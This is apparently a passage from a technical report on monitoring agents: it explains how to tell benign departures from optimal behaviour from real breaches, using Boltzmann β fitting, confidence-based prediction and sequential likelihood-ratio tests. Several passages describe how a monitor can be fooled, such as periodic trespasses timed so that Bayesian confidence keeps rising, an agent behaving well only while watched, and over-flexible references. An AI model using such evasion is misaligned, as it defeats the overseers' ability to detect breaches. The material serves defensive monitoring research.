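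In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player sets a spacecraft down between two flags. The players' inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the real physics did. Software could then work out where a player was trying to go and substitute a command that would get there. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies a related method to foraging, where it can test for superstitions, such as a belief that two independent sources of food are linked.

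A false belief should cause the same error in every task that depends on it, and the error should stop when the agent learns the truth. A monitor can often test this by correcting the agent's information. For example, if a robot has read a corrected map and still takes the same detour every time, the old map does not explain the detour.

### Exploration

An agent that is still learning sometimes chooses an action that it doesn't expect to be the best, to find out what happens. A delivery robot in a new building might try the corridor past the kitchen, even though the one past the lifts has worked so far. If the new corridor is faster, every later trip will benefit. Exploring becomes less useful as the robot gets to know the building, so designers often make learning programs explore less over time. If the chance of exploring at the nth decision is 1/n, the program will make about five exploratory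 choices in its first 100 decisions and two or three in the next 900.

The odd choices should become rarer as the robot gains experience with its particular surroundings, not just as time passes, so a move to another building can reasonably bring them back. They should also favor options with uncertain results, and a twentieth trip through the same restricted door teaches the robot very little. A robot whose policy no longer changes has no reason to experiment for the sake of later runs, though it may still need to explore during the current one. If the specification forbids entering the restricted area, it also forbids entering to learn, unless it makes an exception for learning.

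### Short horizons and temptation

Some agents plan badly in a consistent way. One that looks only ten steps ahead will drive past a charging point if its battery will last for twelve. Its errors will occur mostly when consequences arrive late, and they should disappear if someone makes it look further ahead.

A time-inconsistent agent makes a plan and then abandons it without learning anything new. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). If k is 1 and a step is a day, 100 dollars now is worth more than 110 dollars tomorrow (100 against 55), but 110 dollars in 31 days is worth more than 100 dollars in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). The agent will plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when the thirtieth day comes.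 This can't happen with the usual discount factor γ, because the relative value of two rewards then depends only on the time between them.

Evans and colleagues give the example of a person walking to lunch. Suppose a doughnut shop worth 6 is four steps away, a vegetarian cafe worth 10 is two steps beyond it, and the person divides each value by one plus the number of steps. At the start, the cafe is worth 10/7 = 1.43 and the shop 6/5 = 1.20, so the person sets out for the cafe. One step from the shop, the cafe is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the shop 6/2 = 3, so the person goes in for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call this agent naive. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. Both routes look wasteful. In Evans and colleagues' version, the doughnut chain also has a nearer branch, so the naive agent's route is inefficient whichever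 food the person prefers.

If an observer treats these detours as noise, it can get the preferences backwards. Evans and colleagues considered three lunches, two at the doughnut shop and one at the cafe by the long route. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency attributes the cafe trip to noise and gives a preference for doughnuts. When they showed the same three lunches to 50 people, 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe. With a margin of seven points either way, this is not a clear majority, but about half of the people went against the simple count of lunches.

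One odd route is rarely enough to tell why the walker took it. People who knew nothing about the walker's preferences or knowledge suggested temptation less often than ignorance, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, or a liking for the place chosen. The model also ranked temptation below these explanations. Temptation explains the route only in a narrow range of cases, where the walker prefers the cafe but not so strongly that they would resist the doughnuts.

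Repeated choices are more informative, especially if the distance to the temptation varies. O'Donoghue and Rabin show in *Doing It Now or Later* that naive people put off activities with immediate costs and do those with immediate rewards too soon. People who foresee this problem procrastinate less but do the rewarding activities even sooner. An agent that makes the same choice at every distance shows no sign of time inconsistency and may have a different goal.

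### Errors that a good controller leaves alone

Some deviations don't affect whether an agent succeeds at its task. People who reach for a cup many times nearly always get it, but their hands take a different path each time. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that an optimal controller would behave this way, because it corrects a deviation from its average path only if the deviation interferes with the task. Corrections take effort, and in muscles a stronger command also produces more noise, so a needless correction can do harm.

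The mathematics is easiest when the average state is also the cheapest. Let v be the optimal cost-to-go, H the matrix of its second derivatives at that state, and δ a small deviation. Then

extra cost ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, and corrective command ≈ −KHδ,

where the matrix K depends on how commands move the system and how much effort they take. If Hδ = 0, the deviation has no cost and the controller does nothing about it. Noise continues to push the system in that direction, so the variation builds up there.

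Suppose a cursor sits at the midpoint between your two hands. If your left hand drifts 2 cm to the right, the cursor moves 1 cm off target. If effort grows with the square of the movement, moving both hands 1 cm to the left takes less effort (1 + 1 = 2) than moving the left hand back by 2 cm (4). Your hands end up 2 cm closer together than usual, but the cursor is on target, so no further correction is needed.

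In *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, Diedrichsen (2007) tested ten people. In one session they moved a single cursor at the midpoint of their hands, and in another they moved two cursors, one with each hand. On half of the trials, a robotic handle pushed one hand sideways. Only the pushed hand corrected its movement when there were two cursors, but with one cursor the other hand began to help about 190 milliseconds after the movement started, even on trials where people couldn't see the cursor.

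In trials without a push and with the cursors visible, the correlation between the final positions of the hands was −0.22 for two cursors and −0.81 for one. If both hands vary equally, a correlation of −0.81 means that the difference between their positions has about 9.5 times the variance of their sum, which determines where the single cursor ends up. A monitor that checked each hand separately would detect two imprecise movements but miss how well their errors cancelled out.

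Todorov and Jordan found the same kind of pattern in simulations of a point that had to pass through a series of targets. Its path varied least at the targets. They also report a matching experiment in a companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002).

Real agents follow the principle only partly. In *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* (Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues, 2018), nine people reached for a target that was either 1 cm or more than 30 cm wide. The researchers vibrated an arm muscle to create a false sense that the arm had moved. Corrections were about a third weaker for the wide target than for the narrow one but didn't disappear, and the sideways spread of the endpoints rose only from 0.6 to 0.9 cm. Some of the remaining correction may be a reflex that doesn't depend on the task. Some may also be useful, since the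 hand has to stop moving sideways to come to rest on the target.

Other results go against the principle. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, people needed more precision horizontally than vertically, but there was no evidence that they shifted their variation to the vertical. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* (Osu, Morishige and colleagues, 2015) found that practice made movements more stereotyped and weakened the pattern. The pattern also doesn't prove that the agent is making corrections. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* reproduces it with a model that has no sensory feedback and stiffens the arm by tensing opposing muscles.

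A monitor should weight each deviation by its effect on the task rather than its distance from the average path. The weights have to come from the specification, not from the controller's cost function. If the cost function omits a restricted area beside a robot's route, the controller will treat a drift into that area as harmless.

### When randomness is the best policy

Todorov's biased coin example shows that some randomness is optimal when the objective penalizes control. Randomness also helps against an opponent, because a guard who walks the same round every night is easy to avoid. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows, in a model of selection, that randomness can also help when many copies of an agent face the same uncertainty.

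In each generation of the model, every copy either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards the same action for all copies. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the rest produce none. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does that, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule.

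Let p be the probability that the environment rewards the task, and f the share of copies that choose it. The population is multiplied by mf with probability p and by m(1 − f) otherwise, so its average logarithmic growth is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) to zero gives f = p, so growth is highest when the copies take each action as often as the environment rewards it. Each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% for a copy that always chooses the task. An observer who measured individual regret would therefore judge the policy poor.

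Any mix other than matching reduces growth per generation by the KL divergence from the reward frequencies to the agent's choice frequencies. With f = 0.9 the loss is 0.044 per generation, so after 100 generations the population is about 1% of the size that matching would have produced.

The result depends on how much of the risk the copies share. If each copy faces its own independent draw, always choosing the task is best. If the draw is common to all copies in half of the generations, the best share for the task is 0.88. If the environment never rewards the task in some situation, the best policy never chooses it there. Matching can therefore explain a mixed record only where the environment's rewards are also mixed, so it can't explain a robot that trespasses 5% of the time in a building where nobody ever rewards trespassing.

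Brennan and colleagues show what this kind of selection would favour, but not that it has shaped any deployed system. Their experiments use small neural networks. The best mix also depends on what the environment rewards, good or bad. For example, a test environment that scores only task completion favours agents that always choose the task. Mixed behaviour can also have simpler causes, such as an ambiguous instruction or indifference between two answers.

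### Simple policies that training settles on

Training can leave an agent with a policy that is plainly not the best available. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They study an idealised Bayesian learner that, after n episodes (single attempts at the task), favours the policy with the lowest value of

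nG + λ log n.

Here G is the policy's regret, and λ is a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of the network's parameters perform about as well. Regret dominates eventually, because n grows faster than log n. Before that, a simple policy with higher regret can win. The learner switches from simple policy 1 to complex policy 2 when

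n / log n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in a neural network that controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is often in the top left corner, but it can be anywhere on the grid. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. After a long plateau, it switched to heading for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Later it learned to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average complexity estimates for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329. Under some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle stage.

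The first switch raises complexity by 98. Under the formula, it would occur after about 8,900 episodes if it lowered regret by 0.1, but after about 114,000 if it lowered regret by only 0.01, so small flaws can survive a lot of training. These figures are for the idealised learner, and exactly how it relates to ordinary gradient-based training is an open question. The experiment does support the qualitative prediction that regret falls in sudden steps while complexity rises.

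A mouse in the middle stage that starts above and to the left of the cheese always walks away from it. This is deliberate in a sense, but it results from a crude rule that worked well enough in training. Whether the behaviour is benign depends on the specification. If the designer wanted the mouse to find the cheese wherever it was, Elliott and colleagues would count the agent as misaligned. They also suggest that gathering resources may be simpler for a network to represent than many policies tailored to different tasks, so a simple policy is not necessarily harmless.

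Simplicity is a poor explanation for a departure that adds complexity. For example, an agent that follows a rule during tests and breaks it elsewhere has to represent both the rule and the difference between the two settings. This added complexity is evidence against simplicity as the explanation, but not proof, because what is simple for a network may not look simple to a person.

### Traces and counter-evidence

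Several of these causes can operate at once, and their traces overlap. The last column of the table lists observations that should make a monitor doubt the benign explanation.

| Departure | Expected trace | Observation against the benign reading |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | Errors increase with difficulty and decrease with extra time | The agent fails at easy steps and succeeds at hard ones |
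| False belief | The same error recurs in every task that depends on the belief | The error continues after the agent has received correct information |
| Exploration | Odd choices decline with experience and return in new surroundings | The agent keeps repeating an action with a known result |
| Short horizon | Errors occur where consequences arrive late | The agent plans much further ahead elsewhere in the same task |
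| Time inconsistency | Choices reverse as a reward or cost gets closer | The agent makes the same choice at every distance |
| Minimal intervention | Variation collects in directions that don't affect the task | Large errors that do affect the task go uncorrected |
| Matching under shared risk | Choice frequencies follow reward frequencies in each situation | The agent varies its choice where the environment always rewards the same action |
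| Simple policy from training | One crude rule fails in the same places every time, and further training changes it abruptly | The departure depends on extra conditions, such as whether anyone is watching |

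## Fitting the noise level and checking whether the model explains the agent

To judge whether an agent's departures from optimal behaviour are normal, a monitor also needs to know how often that agent usually errs. In the Boltzmann model this depends on the rationality parameter β, which the monitor can estimate from past behaviour. A low estimate may mean that the agent is erratic, or that the monitor is wrong about what the agent wants or believes.

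### Estimating beta from trusted behaviour

The monitor first collects behaviour that it has reason to trust, such as runs that people have reviewed, on tasks where it can calculate the value of each action. If this record includes undetected breaches, the fitted model will treat breaches as normal.

It then looks for the β that makes the record most probable. For n decisions with chosen actions a₁, …, aₙ, the log-likelihood is

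L(β) = Σ [β Q(aᵢ) − ln Σ exp(β Q(b))],

where the outer sum runs over decisions and the inner sum over the available actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple condition: the average value of the chosen actions must equal the average that the model predicts. The second derivative is minus the sum of the variances of Q under the model, so there is only one peak, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(n × variance).

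Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trusted decisions in the three-action example, where the direct route is worth 10, the detour 9 and the restricted area 4. It takes the direct route 730 times, takes the detour 268 times and enters the restricted area twice, which reviewers attribute to slips. Its average loss is (268 × 1 + 2 × 6)/1,000 = 0.28. A Boltzmann policy has this average loss at β = 1.00, so the estimate of β is 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the robot had taken the direct route every time, the likelihood would keep rising with β and there would be no finite estimate.

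The monitor should then check the fitted model's predictions for each kind of action against trusted decisions left out of the fit. Suppose a second robot takes the direct route 950 times, takes the detour 4 times, and trespasses 46 times. Its total loss is also 280, so its fitted β is also 1.00. The two robots' records have the same likelihood at every β, because L depends only on the total value of the chosen actions. Only the counts of each action distinguish the robots, since the model predicts about 2 trespasses in 1,000 decisions and the second robot has 46.

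In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted β to seven volunteers. The volunteers taught a program about five reward functions on a coloured grid, by steering through the grid and by picking the better of two routes. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β on the other four and tested how well the program could then infer the remaining one. The fitted β worked better than the usual default of 1 for steering, where the researchers had made the controls slippery. People were close to optimal when picking between routes, so fitting mattered less there. The same people needed a different β for each task, so a monitor should refit β when the context changes.

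In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the program then treats mistakes as stronger evidence than they are. At β = 1 a trespass has a probability of about 1 in 550, but at β = 3 it is about 1 in 70 million. They advise erring on the low side, which is sensible for a program that learns rewards but will make a monitor miss breaches. If the true β is 1 and the monitor assumes 0.5, it will predict trespassing in 3% of steps, so the robot could trespass ten times as often as usual and still do so less often than predicted.

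### Beta and the scale of the rewards

Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so a robot with values of 10, 9 and 4 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with values of 20, 18 and 8 and β = 0.5. No amount of data on their choices can distinguish the two. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks the same as an irrational player with a lot at stake.

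Their remedy is to fix the overall size of the rewards in advance. If the assumed size is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated noise will be wrong by the same factor, but the rewards' relative sizes will still be correct. The remedy fails for a player who chooses uniformly, because that player could be either choosing at random or indifferent between the options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise states that estimating β for people who label AI training data requires a known reward function for calibration. The known rewards in the grid experiment served this purpose.

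Choices depend only on the gaps between the options' values, so a monitor doesn't need the absolute values. The gaps must be in fixed units, because β is measured per unit of value. A β of 2 per minute of delay is the same as a β of 120 per hour. If designers double all the rewards that a robot optimises and the monitor keeps using the old ones, the robot will seem twice as rational.

### A low beta as a warning about the model

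The robot with the faulty map nearly always takes the detour, because its map shows an obstruction on the direct route that isn't there. A monitor that fits β using the true values gets 0.26. At that setting, the model predicts the direct route in 50% of steps, the detour in 39% and trespassing in 11%. The robot is very predictable, but the fitted β is low because the monitor doesn't know what the robot's map shows.

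Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) based a method on this weakness in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They wanted a small quadcopter to cross a room without hitting a person walking there. The robot's model assumes that the person takes the shortest path to a known goal. If the person walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, the model's prediction is wrong. The robot can't identify the cause, but it can detect that the person's steps look irrational under its model. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as the robot's confidence in its model rather than as a trait of the person.

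In their model, the value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance then left to the goal. If the goal is 5 metres straight ahead, a 1-metre step at an angle of 45 degrees adds 0.35 metres to the trip. At β = 10, that step is 3% as likely as a straight one, but at β = 0.05 it is 98% as likely. A few diagonal steps are therefore strong evidence for a low β.

The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed action u in state x:

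new belief(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) × old belief(β).

Between observations it also shifts the belief slightly towards uniform, so that old evidence fades and confidence can recover. To predict the person's next position x′, it averages over possible actions and over β:

P(x′ | x) = Σ belief(β) Σ P(x′ | x, u) P(u | x, β).

The outer sum runs over β and the inner sum over u. Applying the step repeatedly gives predictions further ahead. When β is probably low, the predicted positions spread out. The quadcopter rejects any point on its path with more than a 1% chance of collision, so it keeps its distance from the person. If the person could have several goals, the robot keeps a joint belief over β and the goals.

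To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the robot knew the goal and there was nothing in the way, all three versions did about equally well. When the robot didn't know about the coffee spill, the adaptive version stayed further from the person than either fixed version and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal the robot didn't know about, the distances were similar but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. Recorded people can't react to a robot, so the test doesn't cover someone who steps aside or stops to look.

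### One update with three actions

The three-action example illustrates this update. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose β is either 0, meaning that the model explains nothing, or 1. Each observed action then multiplies the odds of β = 0 by the action's probability under β = 0 divided by its probability under β = 1.

| Action | Probability if β = 0 | Probability if β = 1 | Factor for the odds of β = 0 |
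|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 33.3% | 73.0% | 0.457 |
| Detour | 33.3% | 26.8% | 1.24 |
| Restricted area | 33.3% | 0.181% | 184 |

A monitor that gives β = 0 a probability of 1% starts with odds of 1 to 99. One entry to the restricted area raises the odds to 184/99 = 1.86, which is a probability of 65%. The predicted chance that the next action is another trespass rises from 0.5% to 22%. Seven direct choices then multiply the odds by 0.457⁷, or about 0.004, which leaves them slightly below their starting value. If the robot also takes its usual share of detours, cancelling the trespass's effect on the odds requires about ten decisions.

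Good behaviour after a trespass restores confidence in the predictions, but the robot has still entered a forbidden area. A robot could exploit this recovery. If it trespasses on every eighth step and takes the direct route on the other seven, each cycle multiplies the odds of β = 0 by about 0.76. The monitor therefore assigns an ever higher probability to β = 1, even though the robot trespasses about 70 times as often as that model predicts. Bayes' rule only compares the candidate values of β, and here both are wrong. Allowing every value of β helps a little, since the best fit is then 0.37, but that model predicts detours in 38% of steps and this robot takes none.

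### When the warning fails

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to robots that learn what people want. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot's model included three possible aims: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right aim. When they instead kept it away from their own bodies, which was not an aim in the model, β was low for every aim. The robot can use this as a signal to ask for clarification.

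The signal failed when the two aims happened to agree. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the aim was to avoid the laptop. The signal also gave a false warning when people were keeping the cup close to the table. The robot's formula for that aim rewarded lowering the cup to the tabletop immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so their sensible demonstrations looked noisy. The robot identified the right aim in that case when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

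Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can result from either a missing aim or a wrong model of noise, such as one that treats near-identical routes as separate options. Varying the situation helps, because a wrong aim that fits one demonstration is less likely to fit many different ones.

### How quickly an observer can notice

A warning is useful only if it arrives in time. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates how long the robot's learning can take. It treats the robot's belief as the state of a dynamical system and the person's actions as the input. Dynamic programming finds the actions that move the belief to a target, such as 90% confidence, as quickly or as slowly as possible.

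In their driving study, which uses the slowest case, the car has to learn another driver's goal rather than β. A self-driving car is turning left at a junction while an oncoming car may go straight or turn. The self-driving car can prepare for both possibilities at first and commit to one later, but committing too early is dangerous. Bajcsy and colleagues compared three planners in simulation. The first always guarded against both possibilities, the second committed after a rule-of-thumb 0.33 seconds, and the third waited for the calculated worst-case learning time.

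| Planner | Initial belief about the other driver | Average distance left to the goal | Average smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard against both | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Commit after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Commit after 0.33 s | Uniform | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Commit after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Commit after the worst-case time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
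| Commit after the worst-case time | Uniform | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Commit after the worst-case time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

A negative gap means that the cars overlapped. The worst-case planner kept a positive average gap whatever its initial belief, and it got closer to its goal than the planner that never committed. Its gaps varied between runs with standard deviations of about 0.8 metres, so a positive average doesn't mean that every run was safe. Its worst case also excludes any action by the other driver that has a probability below 27% given that driver's goal.

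Bajcsy and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which a robot could infer β. In their simulation, a pedestrian walks through a bookshop, the robot's model assumes that the person is heading for the door, and β is either 0 or 1. Starting from even odds on the two values, the robot needs at least 0.9 to 2.7 seconds to become 90% sure that its model has failed, depending on where the person starts. In that time, the robot makes two to six observations and the person can walk 0.5 to 1.6 metres. These are lower limits because they assume that the person moves in the most revealing way. Detection is slowest in cramped corners, where someone who isn't going to the door may have to set off in the same direction as someone who is.

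An optimistic prior, one that gives the model a high initial probability of being right, makes detection slower still. In the three-action example, a monitor that starts from even odds reaches 90% confidence in β = 0 after one trespass or 11 detours in a row. If it starts from a 1% probability of β = 0, it needs two trespasses or 32 detours. A long record of good behaviour has the same effect as an optimistic prior unless the monitor gives old evidence less weight. How high the odds should be before the monitor raises an alarm depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Sequential tests can control the false alarm rate.

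### Updating safety guarantees as confidence changes

When a robot's confidence in its predictions falls, what it treats as safe should change, but recalculating that can take too long. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do most of the computation in advance. A neural network predicts another car's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution, and they divide its variance by the confidence level β, which can range from 1 down to 0.03. At 0.03, the standard deviation is almost six times as large as at 1. A second network, trained beforehand, takes any range of controls and gives the region the other car could reach within three seconds. Checking this region takes about 4 milliseconds.

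They tested two situations from real traffic data in which the predictor does badly. In one, a car makes a U-turn from the far right lane while the self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second. With a variable β, the self-driving car detects the conflict 52 metres before the stop line and brakes gently to a halt. With the raw predictions, it detects the conflict at 10 metres, but stopping takes 22 metres even under full braking, so the cars collide. In the other situation, a driver runs a stop sign, and the self-driving car detects the conflict at 48 metres with a variable β and at 6 metres with the raw predictions.

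The method delivers less than the word "assurance" suggests. The reachable region covers only the central 7.5% of the predicted probability for each control. Nakamura and Bansal chose this figure to match the size of regions in earlier work. Even at the lowest confidence, it corresponds to about 41% of the original distribution. They also hand-tuned the lower limit on β to perform well in the same two situations.

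More recent work mostly makes the method faster. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep a joint belief over β and the goals, and simulate 8,192 futures in parallel on a graphics processor. This gives about 125 predictions per second for one person and 11 for five people. Their robot moved among up to five people in a room of about 10 by 5 metres, with some near misses that they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. When confidence was low, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot moved too cautiously, until the researchers ruled out sudden fast movements by people who were standing still.

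*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, a 2025 paper with the same kind of two-valued update, uses β to represent whether a person pays attention to danger, rather than rationality or confidence.

### What a single beta hides

Fitting a single β to all of an agent's decisions can hide the conditions under which the agent is careless. Suppose a robot makes 90% of its decisions by day with β = 2 and the rest at night with β = 0.3. If the monitor pools the data, the fitted β is 1.4, which suggests a more careful robot than the one with β = 1. The pooled model predicts a trespass about once in 5,700 steps, but the real rate is about once in 115 overall and once in 12 at night.

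Occasional lapses cause a similar problem. The survey of learning from human feedback describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. At β = 1, adding these lapses reduces the direct route's share only from 73% to 69% but raises trespassing from 0.18% to 3.5%. A monitor that allows for lapses should estimate their rate separately, because lowering β to account for them would also make the model predict too many detours.

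Systematic biases are harder to detect. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted agents, the fitted β stayed about the same across reward functions, and using it usually improved the inferences. For agents that overestimated the chance of good outcomes, β varied from one reward function to another, and fitting it was no better than assuming β = 1. A β that changes between tasks on the same reward scale is therefore a reason to doubt the model, though a stable β is weaker evidence for it. For extremely short-sighted agents, β was stable and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, but many different reward functions fit it about equally well, so the program still couldn't recover the right one.

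## Testing over time whether departures exceed normal variation

A fitted reference policy predicts how often a normal agent will slip, and the monitor must decide when slips have become too frequent. In the three-action example, β = 1 predicts that the delivery robot will take the direct route in 73.0% of its decisions, detour in 26.8% and trespass in 0.18%. Suppose its actual shares shift from these to 72%, 26% and 2%. The robot still divides its choices between the two permitted routes in almost the same proportions, but it trespasses about eleven times as often. The monitor can log each trespass as a breach of the specification. It is harder to determine how many decisions the monitor must observe to show that the trespasses are no longer the occasional slips of a normal robot.

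### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test fixes the sample size in advance. For example, the monitor could look at 100 decisions and raise an alarm if they include two or more trespasses. A normal robot trespasses that often in only 1.4% of such batches, but the monitor keeps testing as the robot works, and after 50 batches the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. A stricter limit for each batch would help only if someone knew in advance how many batches there would be.

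If someone pools all the data and tests it again after every decision at a fixed 5% level, and continues forever, the test is certain to give a false alarm, even if the agent's behaviour never changes. This happens because the average of an unchanged stream keeps fluctuating and will eventually stray beyond any fixed number of standard errors. The monitor therefore needs a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever people check it.

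### The likelihood ratio

The simplest such measure compares two explanations of the record. Let p be the reference policy and q the suspected new behaviour. After n decisions, the likelihood ratio is

Lₙ = [q(a₁)/p(a₁)] × [q(a₂)/p(a₂)] × … × [q(aₙ)/p(aₙ)].

Each decision multiplies the ratio by one factor, or equivalently adds the logarithm of that factor to a running total.

| Action | Reference, p | Suspected, q | Factor q/p | Added to the log |
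|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 73.0% | 72% | 0.987 | −0.013 |
| Detour | 26.8% | 26% | 0.969 | −0.032 |
| Restricted area | 0.18% | 2% | 11.1 | +2.40 |

Ordinary decisions lower the ratio slowly, and a trespass raises it sharply. If the robot is normal, the two effects balance exactly on average, because the average factor under p is Σ p(a) × q(a)/p(a) = Σ q(a) = 1. A process whose average stays constant in this way is called a martingale. One whose average can fall but not rise is called a supermartingale.

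In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If an observer stops as soon as the ratio reaches 1/α, or after n decisions if it hasn't done so, the expected ratio at that moment is at most 1. The runs that reached the threshold contribute at least their probability times 1/α to this expectation, so their probability can't exceed α. The argument works for every n, so the bound holds with no limit on the number of decisions.

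With α = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100. That takes two trespasses in roughly the first dozen decisions, three in the first 145 or four in the first 275. A normal robot has at most a 1% chance of ever setting off this alarm, even if the monitor checks after every decision for years.

Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 adds a lower threshold, at which the observer stops and declares the robot normal. To limit false alarms to about 1% and missed changes to about 5%, the observer raises an alarm at a ratio of 95 and declares the robot normal at 0.05. Clearing a normal robot then takes about 210 decisions on average. Wald and Wolfowitz showed in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average (recounted in Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025, *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*). The two-threshold test suits an audit that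 has to end with a verdict. A permanent monitor doesn't need the lower threshold, because a normal robot may change later.

### How long detection takes

If the robot really does follow q, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by the KL divergence KL(q‖p) per decision. In the example this is 0.72 × (−0.013) + 0.26 × (−0.032) + 0.02 × 2.40, or about 0.030 nats, the unit for evidence measured in natural logarithms. After n decisions, the total is close to n × KL. It reaches the alarm threshold log(1/α) when

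n ≈ log(1/α) / KL(q‖p) = 4.61 / 0.030 ≈ 153.

So a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm needs about 153 decisions, of which about three will be trespasses.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, no test can have a shorter average delay than this figure if it keeps its false-alarm probability at α and is sure to detect the change eventually. The likelihood-ratio test comes close to this lower bound when α is very small. At α = 0.01, the robot's test will take somewhat longer, because the total can cross the threshold only on a trespass and may overshoot it by up to 2.40. The average delay is therefore between 153 and 233 decisions.

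Under this rule, cutting the false-alarm probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the delay. Subtle changes in behaviour take much longer to detect. If the robot's trespassing rate rose to 1% instead of 2%, with the other two shares nearly unchanged, the divergence would fall to about 0.009 and the delay would be about 515 decisions.

### When the reference is uncertain

These figures assume that the normal robot has β = 1 exactly. In practice, the monitor estimates β from trusted behaviour and must limit false alarms whatever the true β is. The hypothesis that the robot is normal therefore covers a set of policies. Agrawal and colleagues' bound still applies, but it now uses the smallest divergence between the robot's actual behaviour and any policy in the set.

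| What the reference allows | Closest policy (direct, detour, restricted) | Divergence per decision | Decisions needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 exactly | 73.0%, 26.8%, 0.18% | 0.030 | 153 |
| β between 0.88 and 1.12 | 70.4%, 29.2%, 0.36% | 0.020 | 231 |
| Any β | 66.5%, 32.5%, 0.91% | 0.014 | 327 |
| Any β, plus any rate of random lapses | 72%, 26%, 2% | 0 | No number is enough |

The second row allows two standard errors either side of an estimate from 1,000 trusted decisions. In the third row, the closest policy has β ≈ 0.72. A careless robot with that β would trespass in nearly 1% of decisions, so the trespasses alone are weaker evidence than before. But the careless robot would also take more detours than this robot does, and the monitor needs the extra decisions partly to detect that difference.

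The last row shows a risk of making the reference more flexible to avoid false alarms. A robot that chooses at random in 5.65% of decisions and otherwise follows β = 1.07 will produce shares of 72%, 26% and 2%. If the reference sets no limit on how often the robot can lapse in this way, the new behaviour will count as normal however much data is collected. The monitor therefore needs an upper limit on the lapse rate as well as an estimate of it.

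Testing against a set of policies requires a more general tool than a single likelihood ratio. An e-process is a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under every policy the hypothesis allows, whenever the observer chooses to stop. Ville's bound carries over, so if the hypothesis is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm at 1/α is at most α. When β is unknown, one can build an e-process by dividing the likelihood of the record so far under q by the highest likelihood that any β gives it. This denominator is at least as large as the likelihood under the true β, so the result never exceeds the ordinary likelihood ratio against the true policy, which already satisfies Ville's inequality.

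### Betting against the reference

The likelihood ratio also requires q, the suspected new behaviour, which a monitor can rarely specify precisely. Chess organisers checking players for computer help have an advantage because they can run the suspected program themselves. It helps other monitors to think of the test as a gamble.

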